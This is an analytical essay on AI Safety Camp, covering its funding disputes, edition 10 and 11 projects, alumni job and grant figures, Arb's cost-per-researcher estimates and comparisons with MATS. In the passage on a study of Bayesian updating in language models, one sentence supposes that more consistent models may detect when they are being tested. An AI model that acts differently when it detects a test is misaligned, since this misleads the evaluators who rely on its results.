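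Habryka had heard at least three or four conversations in which people hesitated about the camp because of Ellen. Linsefors doubted that many stayed away. The recent jump in applications makes it unlikely that many did. Still, Habryka was talking about well-informed people he knew, and the camp could have lost a few strong candidates even as total applications rose.

She also repeated that Ellen had accepted no project she would have rejected. This answers the worry that he was lowering the quality of the projects, at least by her standards, but not Habryka's objection that an organiser influences a community's culture whatever projects he picks.

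Her best argument was that the camp might not exist without Ellen. Other organisers had come and gone, and she estimated that without someone committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50 percent chance of closing each year. Ellen also did nearly all the fundraising. Linsefors had stopped writing grant applications after LTFF agreed in 2021 to pay a colleague's salary but not hers. Nobody was ready to replace Ellen, so donors who objected to him could not fund the same camp under someone else.

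Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave a small amount to recognise the camp's record and popularity. He hesitated to give much more, partly because he disliked the polarisation he thought the stop/pause agenda introduced. He also thought he might prefer AGI to arrive sooner. Ellen replied that most of the camp's projects were not about stopping or pausing AI.

### Was there simply less money?

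Linsefors said money had been scarcer for everyone in AI safety since FTX collapsed. Her example was Lightcone, Habryka's own organisation, which was short of money although she saw no drop in the quality of its work. Her explanation fits how the camp's funding crisis began. The camp lost its FTX money before the Stop/Pause area existed, and SFF cited tighter funding when it gave the camp no main grant in 2024. In 2025, SFF recommended $34.3 million across all applicants, well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and the camp got its $200,000. But a general shortage cannot explain why grantmakers ranked the camp below the projects they funded.

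Chen also worried that other donors' reluctance might mean they knew something he did not. Another donor, Jason, had the same doubt and offered to give only if others offered about 30 times as much. In January 2024, a commenter had put the chance that funders had some good reason not to give at more than 30 percent. Other donors' reluctance was weaker evidence than it seemed, though it was reasonable for a donor with little information to consider it. One evaluator had dealt with the camp for both SFF and LTFF, and Habryka's views were repeated in both fundraising debates, so a few people's doubts could easily look like the judgment of a whole field.

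Lucius Bushnaq, who gave the €5,000 in 2023 and donated again for edition 11, was inclined to ignore the usual funders. He believed they had doubted the camp since its first edition and been wrong every time. This is overstated, because Effective Altruism Funds and SFF had given it $310,000 by July 2022. He also wondered whether the organisers were just bad at fundraising. He may well have been right, because they had admitted spending little time on networking or on explaining their views to funders.

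Habryka's report that people close to the camp thought it had got worse gave Bushnaq "serious pause", and he asked for details. But the recent editions he knew about still looked good to him, and he did not want to let the camp close in the hope that something better would replace it.

The camp's best-known endorsement is from Mowshowitz, who wrote, "By all accounts they are the gold standard for this type of thing." The phrase "by all accounts" shows that he was largely passing on what other people had told him. The camp has dated the quote to both November 2024 and November 2025. The earlier date must be right for the original, because the camp was already quoting him in its appeal for edition 11. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), the second edition of his giving guide, may repeat the line.

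Mowshowitz was also one of the three Freedom Track recommenders for SFF's 2025 grant. Watson, another of the three, had brought her own projects to several editions of the camp and called it "an incredible wellspring of support". SFF does not say which of the three wanted to fund the camp, so the endorsement and the grant may partly reflect the same person's opinion.

The grant shows that Ellen's reputation did not rule out funding everywhere. By then he had publicly organised for Stop AI, and Linsefors, whom Chen had been sorry to see leave, was no longer an organiser. It is harder to tell what the other nine recommenders thought. The Main Track gave MATS $289,000 and the Freedom Track gave it nothing, so a group that gives a programme nothing does not necessarily think it is bad.

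LTFF is closing and will not reconsider its decision. EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund, whose new full-time team says it will also consider programmes that bring people into the field.

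## What the projects and the alumni figures show

AI Safety Camp collected the results of edition 10 in one post, with summaries written by the teams. The summaries give a good idea of what people did in their three months, but it is harder to tell from them whether the work changed anything.

### Campaigning

Chris Gerrby led the team of five that worked on growing PauseAI. The team reported exploring "multiple avenues" of expanding the movement, but did not say whether PauseAI had gained any members.

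Marcel Mir and seven others worked on a course about gaps in the law on companies' use of AI in high-stakes sectors. It covers who is involved and proposes ways to divide liability among them, on the theory that companies will be less reckless if someone is clearly responsible for the harm. The team hoped policymakers, lawyers and researchers would use the course, but named nobody who had.

Finn van der Velde and Sam Kirchner made short videos for Stop AI, gave presentations, and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. They said they had talked to thousands of people. That figure doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, which even a short follow-up survey could have helped measure.

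All three projects reported activity, but none reported an effect on the public, companies or the law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that Kirchner's expulsion from Stop AI and the lockdown at OpenAI that November had raised questions about the pitfalls of building an activist movement around AI safety. These events happened seven months after edition 10 ended, so they are poor evidence about the flyering.

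Ananthi Al Ramiah's edition 11 project was about those pitfalls. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, had criticised the growing belief among safety advocates that they need a mass political constituency. In her plan, which is in AI Safety Camp's list of projects, Al Ramiah took three such dangers seriously: the public may think a well-funded campaign is falsely presented as grassroots, powerful donors or politicians may take it over, and its demands may be incoherent. Her team would study earlier movements, including those for car safety and net neutrality, and run survey experiments to find messages that increase public demand for responsible use of AI without damaging the campaigners' credibility. They would use the results to write a playbook for campaigners and funders.

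The experiments would supply the kind of evidence the flyering lacked, but it is unclear how far the team got. The camp does not seem to have published a collection of edition 11 results like the one for edition 10. The only reported effect is on a team member, Erik Leklem, the donor who was leaving a US government career. He said the camp had been a big part of what moved him to leave.

Some members of these project teams also went on to lead projects. Al Ramiah had been on an edition 10 team that studied the supply chains of AI training to find points for intervening against dangerous development. Manuela García Toro was on the PauseAI growth team before she led the edition 11 project on the psychological risks of chatbots. This fits Linsefors's emphasis on learning by doing.

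### Two projects on European AI rules

Mir had joined the camp a year earlier, just after finishing a law degree. His edition 9 team started with a simple technical way for AI developers to meet the EU AI Act's transparency requirement for training data in a form copyright holders could use. The team submitted its proposal to a consultation by the EU's AI Office, artists' organisations took an interest, and SFF gave the project a $10,000 speculation grant. In his comment on the camp's fundraising page, Mir said the team was still in touch with people in the working groups for the EU's code of practice, but he did not say that regulators had adopted the proposal. He was about to move to Brussels to work for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation.

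This work probably came from Ellen's area of the camp, because he listed AI Act disclosures as an aim of its project for creative professionals. If so, narrow legal work got closer to policymakers than any of the later campaigning projects.

An edition 8 project on policy for high-risk AI grew into the organisation AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, who works there, said that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later, and that EU standards then nearing completion would be "a lot weaker". Gil is judging his own organisation's influence, and a comparison of the drafts before and after its contributions would be more convincing. But SFF, Open Philanthropy and another funder each gave the work between $184,000 and $200,000, presumably after looking at it closely, so the grants are better evidence than a team's own summary.

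### Two studies of language models

Sohaib Imran's edition 10 team asked whether larger language models update probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much evidence should change a probability. Suppose someone's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and they say they prefer reading social observers. If an Austen fan is four times as likely to say this as a Shakespeare fan, the odds on Austen should quadruple.

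Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models follow this rule. For two possible answers, A and B, and a piece of evidence E, they calculated:

- expected update = log [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]
- observed update = log [P(A given E) / P(B given E)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

The probabilities are those the model assigns to the words. In a perfectly consistent model, the two updates are equal. The team scored each model by the correlation between the two updates across 6,460 combinations of answers, evidence and earlier conversation.

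Scores rose with model size in all five model families, apart from one pair of GPT-2 models. In the Llama 3 family, a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 0.66 and one with 8 billion scored 0.74. But all the models' probabilities changed too little in response to evidence. The slope for the larger Llama model was 0.457, so evidence that should quadruple the odds would typically less than double them. About a quarter of that model's updates went in the wrong direction.

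The team published the study at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and thanked the camp for bringing them together. The study is solid but small, and it has clear limits. The largest model had about 14 billion parameters, none of the models had received the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and the probability of a phrase may be a poor guide to the beliefs a model acts on. The benefit for safety is also mixed, because more consistent models should be easier to predict but may be harder to test without the models detecting the test.

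Another edition 10 team, led by Egg Syntax, asked whether language models could do simple science. In the team's pilot, *Numberwang*, models had to find a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers by proposing and testing hypotheses. Most did badly, though the best showed "apparent signs of life". The team then tested models in toy worlds with randomly generated laws. It found that leading models could discover the laws, though not yet reliably, and took this as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

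The team does not appear to have published a full paper, but others have since worked on the same question. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) introduced 118 problems from six disciplines and found that a law proposed by a model can fit the data well without being scientifically valid. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) placed 12 models in environments with altered physics, without any hint that anything was unusual. GPT-6-Astra had a discovery rate of 16.7 percent, and the other 11 models scored zero. Some models noticed anomalies but did not investigate them, while others experimented but worked out only part of the law. The camp's team had set an easier task, at least in the pilot, where the models' task was to find a rule, so these low scores do not contradict the team's result.

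### 43 jobs, 10 organisations and $1.4 million

In its appeal for edition 11, AI Safety Camp credited its alumni with 43 jobs in AI safety, 10 new organisations and $1.4 million in grants for projects that began at the camp.

The number of organisations matches the camp's own list, where exactly ten have at least one alumni founder. They include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, and Stop AI. But the list has only 29 positions described as jobs, plus one contract, four scholarships, seven internships and at least 16 founders, so the total of 43 jobs must include some positions that are not ordinary jobs. The organisers said they knew of only some of the positions alumni had taken, so the true number could well be higher.

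The list includes a job at OpenAI, a job and two internships at DeepMind, and a contract at Anthropic. Just below it, the organisers wrote that they considered positions at OpenAI "net negative" and were seriously concerned about those at other AGI companies. Leaving out these five of at least 57 positions would not change the total much, but it is odd to offer donors a total that includes jobs the organisers think do harm.

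The grants add up to $1.378 million, which matches the camp's rounded figure:

| Project | Edition | Later grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for high-risk AI | 8 | $594,000 | 43% |
| Uncontrollability of AGI | 7 | $305,000 | 22% |
| Modelling cooperation | 3 | $240,000 | 17% |
| Modularity | 6 | $125,000 | 9% |
| Seven others | 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 | $114,000 | 8% |

Two projects received almost two-thirds of the money, and the median project on the list received $30,000. Only two of edition 9's 26 projects are on the list, with $10,000 each, though that edition's projects had had less time to raise money. Gil called the camp's approach "hits based", meaning that a few successes can justify many failures. The grants fit that description, but they also make the $1.4 million weak evidence about a typical project.

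The second-largest item is the uncontrollability work, which Ellen himself leads and which includes the hashiness project. Over a fifth of the $1.378 million total therefore went to research that one of the camp's organisers was already committed to. SFF supplied all of that money and just over half of the total.

### What does a new researcher cost?

The organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess the camp. Two of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni, and Arb is one of the ten organisations on the camp's list. To limit the conflict of interest, Leech gave the main work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. The directors and the organisers could still comment before publication.

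In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) focused on how many people the camp had turned into AI safety researchers. They looked up 101 participants from editions 4 to 6. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published since, not counting their camp project. Holton then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction.

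Arb also surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies. Four of the respondents, or 16.7 percent, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Happy or unhappy alumni may be more likely to answer, so Holton also calculated the rate if the camp had been pivotal for nobody else, which was 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent. He estimated the true rate at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

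For the cost, he assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000:

| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The headline estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out the best and worst cases because it pairs the cheap camp with the low success rate and the expensive camp with the high one. That would make sense if stipends doubled the success rate, but Arb had no evidence that they do. The full range of $6,000 to $60,000 is a fairer estimate, though it also leaves out the participants' unpaid time.

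The success rate also comes from editions 4 to 6, which ran before the camp adopted its current system of project leads, while the budgets were for edition 10. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating such different camps as one programme. Leech replied that the main estimates used only the online editions, but agreed that these estimates probably did not apply more widely.

Arb could not show what alumni would have done without the camp. People apply because they already care about AI safety, and some of the eight who began publishing would probably have done so anyway. Eight of the 24 survey respondents said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Comparing alumni with applicants the camp had narrowly rejected would give much better evidence, although with numbers this small it might take several editions to find a difference.

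Holton and Yagudin did not assess the quality of anyone's research, and they assumed that more AI safety research is good. One alumnus they cited as a success had moved from Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the organisers would presumably count as a loss. Holton and Yagudin thought the camp had mattered less for this person.

The estimate is even less certain when extended to the value of the work. In the comments, Holton suggested that the camp might produce 333 quality-adjusted years of research per $1 million, assuming ten years of work from each new researcher. Joel Becker pointed out that the model Holton was borrowing gave much less weight to future years and to engineers. Holton cut the figure to about 75 and said that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that.

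### The comparison with MATS

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case against the camp in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Ellen and Linsefors's January 2024 appeal. He had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but saw no particular reason to think it still was. He said MATS had become better and more prestigious, and he expected the strongest applicants to go there, to similar programmes or directly to AI companies.

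Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average. She replied that closing it for this reason made sense only if top talent was all that mattered and MATS never rejected anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first condition and thought the second was absurd. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in a comment on the Arb assessment that MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants and turned away many very proficient researchers and engineers. Some people also go from the camp to MATS. One commenter had left his job, spent four months learning and working on a camp project, then attended MATS and received a grant for independent research, so both programmes could count him as a success.

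Kwa also noted that all but two of the papers on the camp's fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. Of those two, one had appeared in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. He thought this was poor for a programme with 52 participants in its latest edition. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the page listed only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had not dropped much. He's right about the yearly rate, although the camp had also grown. Ellen counted about 50 research outputs, including blog posts, and Linsefors pointed out that many alumni had published a lot since leaving the camp. The Bayesian study and several other papers from edition 10 show that teams still produce research, though another workshop paper would not have answered Kwa's criticism.

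Kwa's best objection was that Arb's measure, the number of new researchers, can miss almost everything that matters, because a few researchers do most of the valuable work in any field. He wanted someone to add up the value of the alumni's later research, but had no time to do it himself. Linsefors accepted that a lack of very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp. The camp has some, but she did not know how many would have succeeded without it, and had asked Arb to interview them for a second report.

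Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research who took part in the camp in 2021–22, thought it was clearly worth continuing because he guessed it was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. He thought MATS had more total impact, even though it served fewer people, and that the camp's projects were of lower quality. Another commenter, William Kiely, multiplied Arb's figure by 50 and got an implausible $600,000 to $1.5 million per MATS researcher. Linsefors said Hobbhahn probably meant the cost per participant. The camp spent $600 to $3,000 on each, and she guessed that MATS spent around $50,000, which would make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper.

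Hobbhahn's argument works if an average camp participant gains at least a fiftieth of what a MATS participant gains. That seems likely to me, since MATS also lasts only a few months, but nobody has measured it. Kidd objected that the programmes do different jobs. MATS mainly speeds up people who might enter the field anyway, and he thought each should be judged on how well it does its own job. He also thought Arb had missed one of the camp's benefits, since several MATS alumni said the camp had helped them learn to lead research.

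### What alumni say

Alumni describe something similar to what Kidd says about MATS. JJ Hepburn, who took part in edition 3 and later helped organise the camp, thought it had brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. Bushnaq estimated a year or more, and thought he might never have entered the field otherwise. His edition 6 project continued for two years, first with LTFF grants and then at Apollo. He said about four of the six people on his team there had attended the camp. Arb counted only people who changed direction, so it would have missed much of this benefit.

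Most of these comments appeared on pages asking for money, where satisfied alumni had a reason to speak up. A few comments were less flattering. Linsefors said that one person in the previous edition regretted joining because they could have learned more in other ways. Peter Barnett, who attended in 2021, found the camp somewhat useful but thought his understanding of the problems at the time had been "pretty dumb in hindsight". He was also the former participant who worried about advocacy in Ellen's area. He wanted those teams to study a question, such as how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies using their data, before trying to organise people around it.

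Tristan Williams, who led a project in edition 9, thought he had probably been too inexperienced to lead one at SPAR, another part-time research programme. The camp accepted him largely because of his idea, and two of his team members then moved into AI safety.

Chris Leong, a satisfied project lead, called for a different kind of strictness, in which projects would need a stronger theory of impact. His team had come up with ideas he would not have considered, and the work had led him to plan on building up a field around wise AI advisers instead of researching them himself. He thought researchers with a good sense of what matters are much more valuable than those without one, and that demanding a better argument from each project would help beginners develop it. This requirement would not have excluded Williams, provided he could defend his idea. For edition 12, AI Safety Camp said it intended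 to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously, which is close to what Leong asked for.
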